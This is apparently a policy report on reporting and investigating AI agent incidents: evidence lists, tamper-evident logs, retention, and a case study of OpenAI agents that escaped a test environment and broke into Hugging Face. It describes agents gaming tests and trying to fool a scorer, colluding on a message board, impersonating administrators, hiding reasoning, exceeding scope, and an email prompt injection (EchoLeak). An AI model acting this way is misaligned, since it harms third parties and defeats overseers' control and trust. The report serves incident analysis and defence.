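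A hotline should treat an agent's report as a tip. The agent may have misunderstood what it saw, as Anthropic's models did when they mistook real companies for parts of an exercise. It may also not be who it claims to be. Moody notes that agents on the wiki posed as one of its administrators. Someone who wanted to embarrass a competitor could write false reports, or hide text on a website that leads visiting agents to file the same complaint.

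An agent that contacts an outside hotline may be communicating with a third party without its operator's authorisation. If the agent includes part of a confidential file as evidence, the report could itself be an incident. Operators that want their agents to use a hotline would have to authorise this in advance and limit what the agents may send.

The volume of reports could also be a problem. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) ran a five-week bounty for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. They received 295 submissions and gave awards to nine, or about 3%. The organisers wanted clear and reproducible cases, so the rest were not necessarily false, but somebody had to read them all. An agent could write 295 reports in an afternoon. If each report had to include a page address and the time of the event, analysts could check the claim without trusting the agent that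 made it.

### Thirty incidents or tens of thousands

Published totals differ too widely to establish the scale of the problem. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, according to ITWeb. On 26 September 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

Both figures could be right, because they count different things. According to ITWeb, the Vienna incidents included unauthorised deletions of files and databases, intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. The larger figure includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and most caused no real-world harm. Some came from tests that resemble red-teaming, in which a company deliberately tries to make its model misbehave, according to Tom's Hardware. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’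 of security incidents* notes that Axios relied on unnamed sources, so the number is best taken as an order of magnitude.

A laboratory could easily reach such numbers. In two adversarial evaluations that Anthropic ran without safeguards, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox or tamper with it in 1.5% of runs. The tasks could not be solved any other way, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower. But 100,000 such runs would produce 1,500 episodes, and perhaps none of them would affect anyone outside the laboratory.

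Other collections have their own rules about what to include. The Orca AI Incident Archive, which the company FlashLabs published in September, has 354 records. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026) reports that 138 are accidents and the rest are research, policy developments, vulnerabilities and threat reports. Only 127 records involve confirmed harm, and only 25 are labelled as runaway agents. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* includes attacks on agents, but it accepts only disclosed events with a supporting source, and its staff set aside whatever they cannot verify. This rule makes the list reliable, but a count of its entries would be a poor estimate of how often agents misbehave.

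Even a single event can be hard to count. The wiki episode could be one incident, or 3,700 if each name the agents gave themselves counts as an agent, or 18,000 if each message counts. The OECD's incident monitor, which uses machine-written summaries, has several entries for it. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the takeover to spring 2024, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023. A third, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines it with the attack on Hugging Face. Adding up these entries would count the wiki episode three times and place agent swarms in years when there were none.

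Public databases have a larger gap in their coverage of training and testing. In MIT's overview of the AI Incident Database, a long-running public collection, a language model classified only 2% of incidents as happening before a system's release. But the OpenAI and Anthropic cases in the table all seem to have happened during training or testing. The 2% most likely reflects what outsiders can see. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) makes the related criticism that existing reporting processes rely largely on public data and therefore lack information such as an agent's written reasoning and browser history.

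Trends are no easier to interpret than totals. The Orca archive has 121 records for 2025 and 232 for the first nine months of 2026, with a peak of 51 in September. By then, more agents were in use and they were more capable. But volunteers also began searching for agent activity that month, and the archive's maintainers still add records to earlier months. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, classifies adverse-event reporting, the type of system used for side effects of medicines, as passive monitoring. The people who run such a system wait for reports, so its numbers rise when reporting improves, even if nothing else has changed.

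### Estimating what nobody saw

If two sources cover the same kind of event, the overlap between them gives a rough idea of how many events are missing from both. Biologists use this method, known as capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and count how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies find 40 events in their logs, that outsiders report 25, and that 10 events are on both lists. The logs contain 10 of the outsiders' 25 events, or 40%. If the outsiders' events are typical, the logs contain about 40% of all events, and since they contain 40, there must be about 100. The general formula is

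total ≈ (events on the first list × events on the second list) ÷ events on both lists,

which here gives 40 × 25 ÷ 10 = 100. The two lists together name 55 different events, because the 10 shared ones count only once. That leaves about 45 that nobody saw. With so small an overlap, chance matters a good deal. If 7 events had been on both lists instead of 10, the estimate would have been 143.

A more serious problem is that the method assumes the sources are independent, meaning that an event on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other. In practice, events that are easy to notice tend to end up on both. Suppose there are 100 events, of which 50 are easy to notice and 50 are hard to notice. The logs catch 60% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, which again makes 40. Outsiders catch 40% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, which makes 25. On average, 12 easy events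 and one hard event will be on both lists, so the formula gives 40 × 25 ÷ 13, or about 77. That estimate is nearly a quarter too low, and most of the events missing from both lists are hard to notice.

OpenAI has produced something close to a real example. Its internal monitor, which uses GPT-5.4 to review the work of coding agents, found every incident that employees had reported and some that they had not, according to AiNews. The monitor may still have missed incidents, even though the formula implies that it missed none because its list includes everything on the employees' list. Employees and the monitor may both have caught the obvious cases, and an agent that concealed its actions well enough could have escaped both.

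Dependence can also make the estimate too high. Anthropic searched its own tests for break-ins, and the volunteers searched public websites for messages between agents. Even if both searches were excellent, their lists would hardly overlap, and the formula would give an enormous total, or no estimate if the overlap were zero. The method only works if both searches could have found the same events.

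SAFE could in principle collect two lists whose overlap could be used to estimate how many events are missing, one from the operators of agents and one from the organisations that the agents reached. But the draft also wants members to notify affected organisations as soon as possible. If a supplier learns of a strange login from the agent's operator and then files a report, the event will be on both lists although only one party discovered it. Enough such reports would inflate the overlap and make the estimate too low.

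### What to record about the search

The remedy is to ask everyone who files a report how they first learned of the event, whether from an alarm, a log search, another organisation, a journalist or a stranger. Analysts could then exclude reports that were only prompted by someone else's report. They could also see which methods detect incidents early, especially if each report gave separate times for the event, the first alert, the human response and the end of the activity.

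They would also need to know how much activity each company had searched. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, and Google's hacked three companies. Anthropic published the number of runs it reviewed, so readers can calculate a rate of incidents, at least for that kind of test. Tom's Hardware gives no such number for Google, so nobody can tell whether one company's models exceed their scope more often than the other's.

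Searches that find nothing are informative too. If a company checks 3,000 runs and finds no incident, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000, by a standard rule of thumb that divides three by the number of runs. This assumes the search would have recognised any incident in those runs. A company could test that by planting ten known examples in its logs and counting how many the search finds.

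SAFE's reporting triggers, as Axios describes them, all concern events, so a member that searched carefully and found nothing would have nothing to file. A short periodic report would fill this gap by giving the number of runs searched, the kind of task, the period covered, and what the search was looking for. This would be more work for members, but it would show when a high count of incidents only reflects a thorough search.

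## What evidence has to be kept

Evidence about an incident soon starts to disappear. Temporary machines shut down when a task ends, logs expire, and engineers hurry to change the settings that let the agent out before anybody has copied them. Xiyue (2026) proposes in *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* that organisations spend the first six hours preserving evidence rather than interpreting it, since at that stage they may know only that something unusual happened.

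SAFE would require its members to preserve evidence. According to Axios, this includes prompts, agent traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials.

### The six items on SAFE's list

Each item is evidence on a different question about the invented agent that found a password in a project file and used it to log in to a supplier's server.

Prompts show what people asked the agent to do. They include the user's request and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or operator adds to every session. Without the prompts, the company can't show whether the agent exceeded its task or an engineer told it to fetch the code from the supplier.

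The trace shows what the agent read before it acted, and in what order. If an attacker hid instructions in a file or web page that the agent opened, they would appear in the trace, so nobody can rule out prompt injection without it. Tool calls are part of the trace but are worth listing separately, because summaries tend to drop their details. "Ran a command" could describe the login or a harmless listing of files, so investigators need the exact command and its result.

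Identities are the account the agent used and the person or program that started it. If the agent works under an engineer's own account, the supplier's log will contain the engineer's name, and it may be impossible to tell afterwards whether the engineer or the agent logged in.

Permissions cover everything the account could have done at that moment, including what the agent never tried. Engineers can use them to tell whether a safeguard failed or was never set up. If a firewall rule should have blocked the connection to the supplier, they have to find out why it didn't, but if there was no rule they only have to write one. The company needs a snapshot from the time of the event because the sensible first response to an incident is to tighten the permissions.

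The supplier needs to know which credentials to cancel. The company needs to know how the agent got them, because a password left in a forgotten file calls for a different repair from one that an engineer pasted into the prompt. Ezell and colleagues list several routes: the user or the developer may have supplied the credentials, or the agent may have created its own account.

### What else an investigation would need

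These six items would not be enough for the whole-system reviews the Linux Foundation describes, which also cover safeguards, runtime environments and monitoring. Axios presents its list as examples, so the draft may require more, but a final text should name at least four more kinds of evidence.

One kind of evidence is the configuration, meaning the exact versions of the model and harness and the settings they ran with. The same agent may behave differently each time, so a single repeat run that goes well proves little, and a repeat with a newer version proves even less. Ezell and colleagues also want developers to keep a log of changes between versions. They cite an April 2025 OpenAI update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination. It could hardly have concluded this without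 knowing what had changed.

The evidence should also include each human approval and what the person saw when giving it. An engineer who clicks "approve" next to "run fix.sh" may be approving a script they have never opened. Without a record of the approval, a company can't tell whether the agent got around human oversight or a person approved the action.

Outside artefacts are whatever the agent left on other people's systems, such as an uploaded package, an edited page or an entry in a login record. They are the only check on the operator's version of what happened there. They are also easy to lose, because the people who have them may take them for rubbish. The moderator of the German wiki, for example, deleted the first posts as spam.

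Finally, somebody has to combine these records into one timeline. The harness may show a login command, the supplier's server a successful login and the firewall a large download. Together these suggest a copied database, but only if the download came after the login. The timeline is therefore reliable only if the systems' clocks match or the differences between them are recorded.

### How far the harness works as a flight recorder

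An aircraft's flight recorders store instrument readings and cockpit sound in a crash-resistant case, so accident investigators do not have to rely on memory. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA compared the harness to a flight recorder, telling Axios that it "has visibility into everything the agent is doing". He argued that if security experts could read the harness's recordings after an accident, they could make better decisions about which controls the industry needs.

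Much of this is right, and companies can already keep such recordings on a large scale. ITmedia's *「AIエージェントはモデルだけじゃない」 NVIDIAらが説く“エージェント防御”の勘所と共有の仕組み* (2026) describes a system from Uber, now partly open source, that reconstructs the chain from prompt to reasoning to tool call to result. It handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day on 30,000 devices.

The log does not capture everything, however. If the agent writes a short script and asks the harness to run it, the log will contain the script, the command that started it and whatever the script prints. If the script connects to forty computers and then prints "done", the log will include the word "done" but no record of the connections themselves. Investigators could still work out what happened from the script's text, unless the script downloaded a second program and ran that.

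The gap is wider when the code runs on someone else's machine. If the agent logs in to the supplier's server and installs a program that runs there every night, the harness records the installation but not what the program does afterwards. In the PyPI case, a harness could log the upload of the malicious package but not what the package did on the computers of people who installed it. When agents leave messages for one another on a public wiki, each harness records only its own agent's part of the conversation.

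A flight recorder also takes no part in flying the aircraft, whereas the harness carries out the agent's actions. A fault in the harness can therefore both cause an incident and spoil the evidence of it. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because the software around the model doesn't pass on all the error messages. A harness may also keep its log in an ordinary file on the machine where the agent works, and an agent with enough permissions could edit it.

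A diagram of an agent system on the Open Secure AI Alliance's website seems to show a better arrangement. It puts evidence in a "trusted foundation", along with isolation and protected keys, and shows the harness as a different layer. Logs from the operating system, the network equipment and the affected server would fill many of the gaps described above. Air accident investigators likewise use radar tracks and wreckage as well as flight recorders.

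### Matching evidence to causes

How much evidence investigators need depends on which explanations they want to test. Ezell and colleagues start from aviation's methods for analysing human error, which treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three classes.

| Class of cause | What belongs to it | Information that helps to test it |
|---|---|---|
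| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, the software around the model | System prompt, logs of each software component, documentation, change logs |
| Contextual factors | The task, the available tools, the information the agent found or lacked | User prompts, outside content the agent read, details of each tool and its state |
| Cognitive errors | Failures of observation, understanding, decision or execution | Reasoning, responses and actions, in order and with times |

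Reasoning, actions and times help with all three classes, which is a good reason to save the trace first. The researchers stress that "cognitive error" refers to faults in an agent's behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind.

Suppose the project folder contained a note that the supplier's server was off limits, but the agent logged in. Any of the four kinds of cognitive error could explain the login. The agent may never have taken in the note (observation), or it may have processed the note but mistaken the server for a test copy (understanding). It may have identified the server correctly and logged in anyway (decision), or tried to open a local copy and used the wrong address (execution). The supplier would see the same login in all four cases. The trace would show whether the agent had opened the note, and the written reasoning might help to distinguish the other possibilities.

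Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public advisories describe what happened, but not whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own requests or recognised them as hostile and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning, and the documentation of Microsoft's defences before and after the fix.

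The EchoLeak exercise shows which evidence is missing from public accounts, but not whether investigators who had that evidence would reach the right answer. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis "nascent" in AI safety, which seems fair. Still, the framework exposes a weakness in SAFE's list. An operator that saved all six items could say a good deal about the task, the tools and the agent's behaviour, but little about how training contributed to the incident. It would need documents that only the developer has, and the developer might not belong to the scheme.

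### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. Investigators should keep this text because it can reveal an agent's plans. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought contained an explicit plan to cheat in an evaluation by skipping the tests of its code.

However, the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. Ezell and colleagues cite research on this, and a finding that strong penalties for reasoning about cheating can lead models to hide the behaviour. A developer that trains a model to write innocent-looking reasoning may damage the evidence it would need after an incident. In the Hugging Face intrusion, even the apparent commands were sometimes misleading.

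An explanation the agent gives afterwards is even weaker evidence. When an engineer asks the model why it logged in, the model generates a new answer from the question and whatever part of the trace is still in its input. The answer may be correct, but it would be just as fluent if the relevant part of the trace were missing.

In some products the developer encrypts the agent's reasoning, so the operator can log it but can't read it. Only the developer can decrypt it, so an investigation depends on the developer's cooperation.

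The agent's account is best used as a lead for investigators to check. If the model wrote that it would copy only one file, investigators can use the supplier's server log to see whether it did, and should give the log more weight if the two disagree.

### A hash chain in three steps

Server logs and traces are only better evidence if nobody has altered them. Operators can't make alteration impossible, but they can make it detectable, usually with a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint. A hash chain uses these fingerprints to tie each log entry to all the entries before it.

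1. The harness writes the first entry, "10:14:07, opened settings.old", and calculates its fingerprint, say 3f9a.
2. It writes the second entry, "10:14:33, logged in to supplier's server", puts 3f9a in front of it and calculates the fingerprint of the two together, say b27c.
3. It writes the third entry, "10:15:10, copied one file", puts b27c in front of it and gets 91e4.

In symbols, with H for the hash function, e for an entry and ‖ for joining two texts,

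h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂), h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃).

The fingerprints here are invented and much shorter than real ones. If someone later rewrites the second entry to hide the login, its fingerprint will change from b27c, and the third entry's will change from 91e4.

The person who rewrites the entry could also recalculate every later fingerprint, and the new chain would look intact. So the operator has to regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone outside its control. Anyone who holds 91e4 can then check the first three entries, although the fingerprint alone reveals nothing useful about them. This would suit a confidential exchange, because members could deposit one fingerprint a day with SAFE and hand over the text only if an incident occurred.

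### The IETF draft on agent records

Members' logs may be impossible to compare even if they all use hash chains, because each harness has its own format. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) propose a common format in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, which they have submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body that develops technical standards for the internet. In slides for an IETF meeting, Birkholz and colleagues describe the problem as checking whether an agent really did what it says it did.

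The text by Birkholz and colleagues is an Internet-Draft, a working document that lapses after six months unless its authors replace it. The first version dates from February 2026, and they issued a revision on 31 August. It is not a standard, but the IETF's *References to draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* lists other drafts that already refer to it, including one on auditing how agents delegate work. An international standards committee is separately developing a standard for AI system logging.

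A record in this format identifies the session, the model and its provider, and can also give the version of the harness and the place where the agent was working. The main part is an ordered list of five types of entry: messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning, and system events such as a change of permissions. A shared number can link each tool call to its result. The format has no dedicated place for a human approval, although an operator could log one as a system event. In the February version, the time of each entry is optional, so a valid record could still be of little use for a timeline. If SAFE adopted the format, it would have to make some of the optional fields compulsory.

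The recording software signs the record by putting it into a digital envelope and using a secret key to calculate a signature over the contents and a header. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the signed parts have changed. The envelope also has an unsigned label with the session number, vendor and times, so that software can sort records without opening them. Someone could alter this label without invalidating the signature, so analysts should compare it with the contents.

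Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a valid signature shows who produced the record but doesn't guarantee that the contents are true. It can't reveal changes made before signing. The draft allows signing only at the end of a session or at set checkpoints, so if an agent works for three days and the operator signs once at the end, someone could edit the log at any time during those three days. The times in the record are also the signer's own claims. A company that wants to disown a signed record can claim that its key was stolen.

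Outside witnesses would help with the last two problems. The draft suggests that operators register signed records with a transparency service, which is a log run by another party where entries can be added but never removed. The service returns a receipt showing that the record existed by a certain time. Signing and registering records doesn't help if the agent controls its own recording, since it can then omit or falsify entries before anybody signs them. The format therefore has an optional field for the name of the recording tool, so that readers can judge how independent the tool was of the agent.

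### A sample record

A first report to SAFE could be much shorter than the evidence behind it. The invented record below concerns the login to the supplier's server and contains only what a person or system observed.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Event on 2 March, report on 4 March | Operator |
| Task | "Repair the invoice program so that its tests pass." | Harness log, entry 1 |
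| Written scope | Read and edit the project folder; run the tests. No rule about passwords or outside servers | Work order |
| Configuration | Model A, version 4.2; harness B, version 1.8 | Harness log |
| Identity | Account repair-agent-03; an engineer in the billing team started it | Account system |
| Permissions | Project folder; all outgoing network connections | Snapshot from 11:10 |
| Credential | Supplier account build-reader, password in settings.old; the supplier cancelled it at 11:40 | Harness log, supplier |
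| Human approvals | Engineer approved the task at 09:58; none after that | Harness log |
| Timeline | 10:14:07 agent opens settings.old; 10:14:33 login succeeds; 10:15:10 agent copies one file; 10:31 tests pass; 11:05 operator stops deletion of logs; 11:25 operator calls supplier | Harness log, operator |
| Written reasoning | "The old settings may still work." | Harness log, entry 43 |
| Outside artefacts | Supplier's log has one login by build-reader that day, at 10:16:33 | Supplier |
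| Discovery | Engineer noticed an unfamiliar file at 10:50 while reviewing the agent's changes | Engineer |
| Missing evidence | Supplier's record of opened files; developer's safety-filter logs | Operator |

The operator's conclusions go in a separate table, each with its basis and the evidence that would overturn it.

| Inference | Basis | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The login was outside the agent's scope | The written scope covers only the project folder | An earlier instruction to use the supplier's server |
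| Both logs show the same login, and the clocks differ by two minutes | Each log has only one | A second login in either log |
| No attacker directed the agent | No such instruction in the prompt or the 17 files the agent opened | Hidden text that the harness failed to log |
| The agent logged in because the program lacked a file | The order of events and the written reasoning | Repeat runs in which it logs in although the file is there |
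| The agent copied nothing else | Harness log | The supplier's record of opened files |

Some entries could easily end up in the wrong table. The model's statement "The old settings may still work" is an observation, but the claim that this was its reason for logging in is an inference. The two-minute difference between the clocks is also an inference, because it assumes that the two logs describe the same login.

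Keeping the tables apart also makes the four-business-day deadline easier to meet, because the company can file the observations and leave the inferences blank. Analysts can later revise a conclusion without changing the observations behind it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists how to balance fixed categories with open-ended reporting as an unsettled question. The fixed fields above would let analysts count and compare incidents, but a real form should also have space for free text, since the next incident may involve something that none of the fields covers.

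### Storage, privacy and live credentials

Storage space is a weak objection to keeping text logs, though companies will raise it. If each of Uber's 200,000 daily sessions produced one megabyte of logs, which is only a guess, the total would be 200 gigabytes a day, or 73 terabytes a year. That would fit on four large hard disks. Logs from agents that operate a web browser may consist of screenshots, and a hundred screenshots of one megabyte each would make every session a hundred times as large. To save space, an operator could keep screenshots only around logins, payments and uploads, and keep the text of everything else.

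Privacy is a more serious difficulty. Prompts contain names, medical questions and business plans, and the results of tool calls may contain other people's records. Ezell and colleagues suggest that reports include only redacted or non-sensitive parts of the log, while developers and operators keep the full version for investigators who ask for it. Investigators may need the full version because redaction can remove evidence of the cause. If an attacker hid instructions in a customer's email, a report without the email will not explain the incident.

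The full log should be kept in sealed storage, meaning an encrypted copy that nobody can open alone, with a record of everyone who opens it. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026), which compares SAFE with NASA's aviation reporting system, describes de-identification in SAFE as a design principle that nobody had yet implemented.

Deleting private data from a hash chain would alter the later fingerprints, so the operator should keep the prompt itself outside the chain and put only its fingerprint in. The operator can then delete the prompt when the law or its own policy requires, and the rest of the chain can still be verified. Birkholz and colleagues recommend this kind of separation. If the text is short, such as a telephone number, anyone could identify it by calculating the fingerprint of every possible number until one matched. To prevent this, the software should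 add a long random number to the text before calculating the fingerprint, and delete the random number along with the text.

Live credentials in logs are dangerous because whoever steals the log can use them. SAFE's requirement to preserve credentials would be reckless if it meant storing working passwords. The sample record instead lists the account, where the agent found the password and when the supplier cancelled it, which is enough for most investigations. Software can also remove anything that looks like a key before writing the log, but it will miss some, so operators should cancel every credential the agent could have read.

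Stored logs can cause new incidents. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a malicious prompt in a record may take effect when another AI system processes the record. An exchange that used AI agents to read its reports would need to give those agents very few permissions.

### How long to keep the logs

The most damaging objection may be that the logs will already be gone. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered some approved customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it.

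Thirty days is short compared with the time it takes to discover incidents. The evidence of Anthropic's April break-in was at least 84 days old when the company began its search, so Anthropic had evidently kept those logs longer than its default for customers.

The usual remedy is a hold, which stops automatic deletion as soon as somebody suspects an incident. It should cover more than the session in question, because earlier sessions with the same model, credential or target may contain failed attempts that nobody noticed. Holds need little extra storage, since they affect few logs, and they limit how much private data a company keeps. But a hold can't recover deleted logs, so it only works if the default retention period is longer than the usual delay in discovering an incident.

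Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping logs for at least 12 months. They say the EU's AI Act requires six months for high-risk systems, the payment-card industry requires 12, and US federal rules require 12 months of readily available logs and another 18 months of logs in cheaper storage. Keeping logs for a year would have covered both Anthropic's break-ins and the activity on the German wiki.

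Keeping every conversation for a year would be hard to defend to users, since most of their sessions put no one at risk. Ezell and colleagues propose a reasonable compromise of keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent can make purchases or use someone's accounts. Under that rule, a developer would keep a full year of logs for an agent with unrestricted network access and permission to run commands, but not for a chatbot that only answers questions. If a customer's agreement bars the developer from storing anything, the customer would have to keep the log. Otherwise, little evidence of an incident would remain except what the affected organisation happened to save.

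## Finding causes and testing corrections

After the July 2026 intrusion into its systems, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. Within days it knew how the intruder had got in, and it had closed the gaps. Finding out who was behind the attack and why took up to six more weeks and depended on OpenAI's records.

Hugging Face, OpenAI and a group of outside researchers each published an account of the intrusion. Because of these accounts, the intrusion is the best available case for examining how analysts at an exchange like SAFE would find causes and how they could tell whether a correction had worked.

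### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can use a particular software flaw to break into a target program. An agent proves success by retrieving a string of text called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a JFrog package store that OpenAI hosted itself. The agents used the store to post messages to each other and to get out of the test environment.

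| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training use Artifactory to exchange notes and reach the internet | A team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security tool flags network scanning by agents in an ExploitGym run | OpenAI's responders, who let the run continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find signs of a takeover of Artifactory and rebuild it | OpenAI's security team |
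| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, but not whose agents they were |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity around Artifactory | OpenAI, which sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare stolen credentials | Both companies |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concentrates on the early alerts, which OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

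Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an autonomous attacker running on an unknown model. A fuller timeline followed at the end of the month. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the timeline's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from logs that the agents left on an outside server and matched them with logs from its own platform. It retrieved the agents' logs while shutting the agents out. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets with apparent links to ExploitGym or a related test. Hugging Face inferred that the agents had come to steal the test's solutions. One of its engineers told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

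The safety filters of commercial models blocked this forensic work, so Hugging Face did it with an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. The filters later stopped the outside researchers too, until OpenAI gave them access to a model without filters. Hugging Face had no such arrangement with anyone. It advises other companies to find and vet a capable model they can run themselves before an incident occurs. An exchange whose analysts read attack logs every week would need such a model even more.

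The outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, supposedly isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them used the board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some safeguards switched off.

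### Conclusions that needed more than one set of records

Neither company could have established responsibility from its own logs. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own response to the break-in. It had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls the cancelled credentials his favourite detail. The discovery also involved a lot of luck, since OpenAI found the connection while trying to help Hugging Face.

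Establishing the agents' motive required three sets of records. Hugging Face could see which datasets the agents opened, so it was reasonable to guess that they wanted to steal the solutions. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning, which suggested a different motive. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts for the intended method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's settings showed that its version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags.

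The remedy depends on the cause. If the agents had been looking for the solutions, OpenAI could have discouraged them by keeping the solutions off the internet. That would have done little to stop agents that already had the flags and were trying to satisfy a check that didn't exist.

The public accounts have become more cautious on this point. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a later edit replaced strong wording about answer keys with a statement about apparent connections. He argues that such dated corrections are a strength because they preserve what each organisation knew and when. A shared record should keep them too, including any from the affected organisation.

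Both companies also had to check the damage. OpenAI's investigation found that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Only Hugging Face could check whether the agents had tampered with the public models that people download from its site, and it found no evidence that they had.

The causes each party identified depended on the records it had. Hugging Face blamed two flaws in the software that processes uploaded datasets. Wijk and colleagues, who worked from transcripts, pointed to impossible tasks, a package store that let agents see one another's activity, and budgets large enough for some agents to run for days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also draws on training data and names four patterns of behaviour: cheating to earn a higher score, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible,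 unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. These lists are compatible, but correcting the causes on only one of them would leave the others in place.

### SAFE's review of every layer

SAFE addresses this problem with the whole-system review that the Linux Foundation describes. The foundation's list of layers omits instructions, but any review of an agent that exceeded its task should cover them, so the table adds them. The table applies the review to the Hugging Face case, using findings from OpenAI and from Wijk and colleagues. The last column gives one way to test a correction in each layer.

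| Layer | What went wrong | A test of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Training had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and cheating | Count how often the retrained model does so on the same tasks |
| Instructions | Agents had to use one particular flaw, which on some tasks was impossible | Let agents declare a task impossible and see whether fewer look for another way |
| Safeguards | OpenAI had switched off filters and used a light system prompt | Repeat the tasks with the prompt that customers' agents get |
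| Tools | Agents working separately shared one package store | Leave a note in one run and check whether another run can read it |
| Environment | The package store could reach the internet | Have a separate team try to get out |
| Monitoring | Monitoring of agents' reasoning concentrated on coding work, not research runs | Replay the July logs and time the first alert |
| Human operations | The team that saw the message board in May and the leaders who responded in July lacked a shared picture | Hold an unannounced drill and time how long it takes to stop a run |
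| Supply chain | Artifactory had unknown flaws, and users' credentials were exposed online | Have the vendor reproduce each flaw and check the patch |

OpenAI has tried some of these tests. In preliminary experiments, the system prompt and harness of its coding product reduced the agents' tendency to break into outside infrastructure by more than 99%. This suggests that safeguards matter a great deal, but tests like ExploitGym need stronger isolation instead, because OpenAI deliberately weakens the safeguards in them to find out what a model can do.

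OpenAI also states that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but the company tuned its monitors using the behaviour seen in this incident, which makes the result less impressive. A fairer test came on 20 September, in the training run where an agent reached a public chatbot. The monitoring worked, but staff responded slowly. OpenAI's August plan expected them to pause a run if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, and they took about two and a half hours to pause this one.

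### Why one faulty part is not enough

The layered review is a form of systems-based accident analysis, in which investigators treat an accident as the product of several conditions and examine why each safeguard failed to stop it. The alternative, finding the broken part and replacing it, is quicker and usually enough for a burst pipe.

OpenAI's response on 5 July came close to this alternative. Staff found a flaw in Artifactory, blocked it, removed a shared credential and told JFrog. These steps were sensible, but OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July agents were on the internet again by another route. The repair had left the other conditions in place, including the impossible tasks, a model trained to persist, and a package store with an outside connection.

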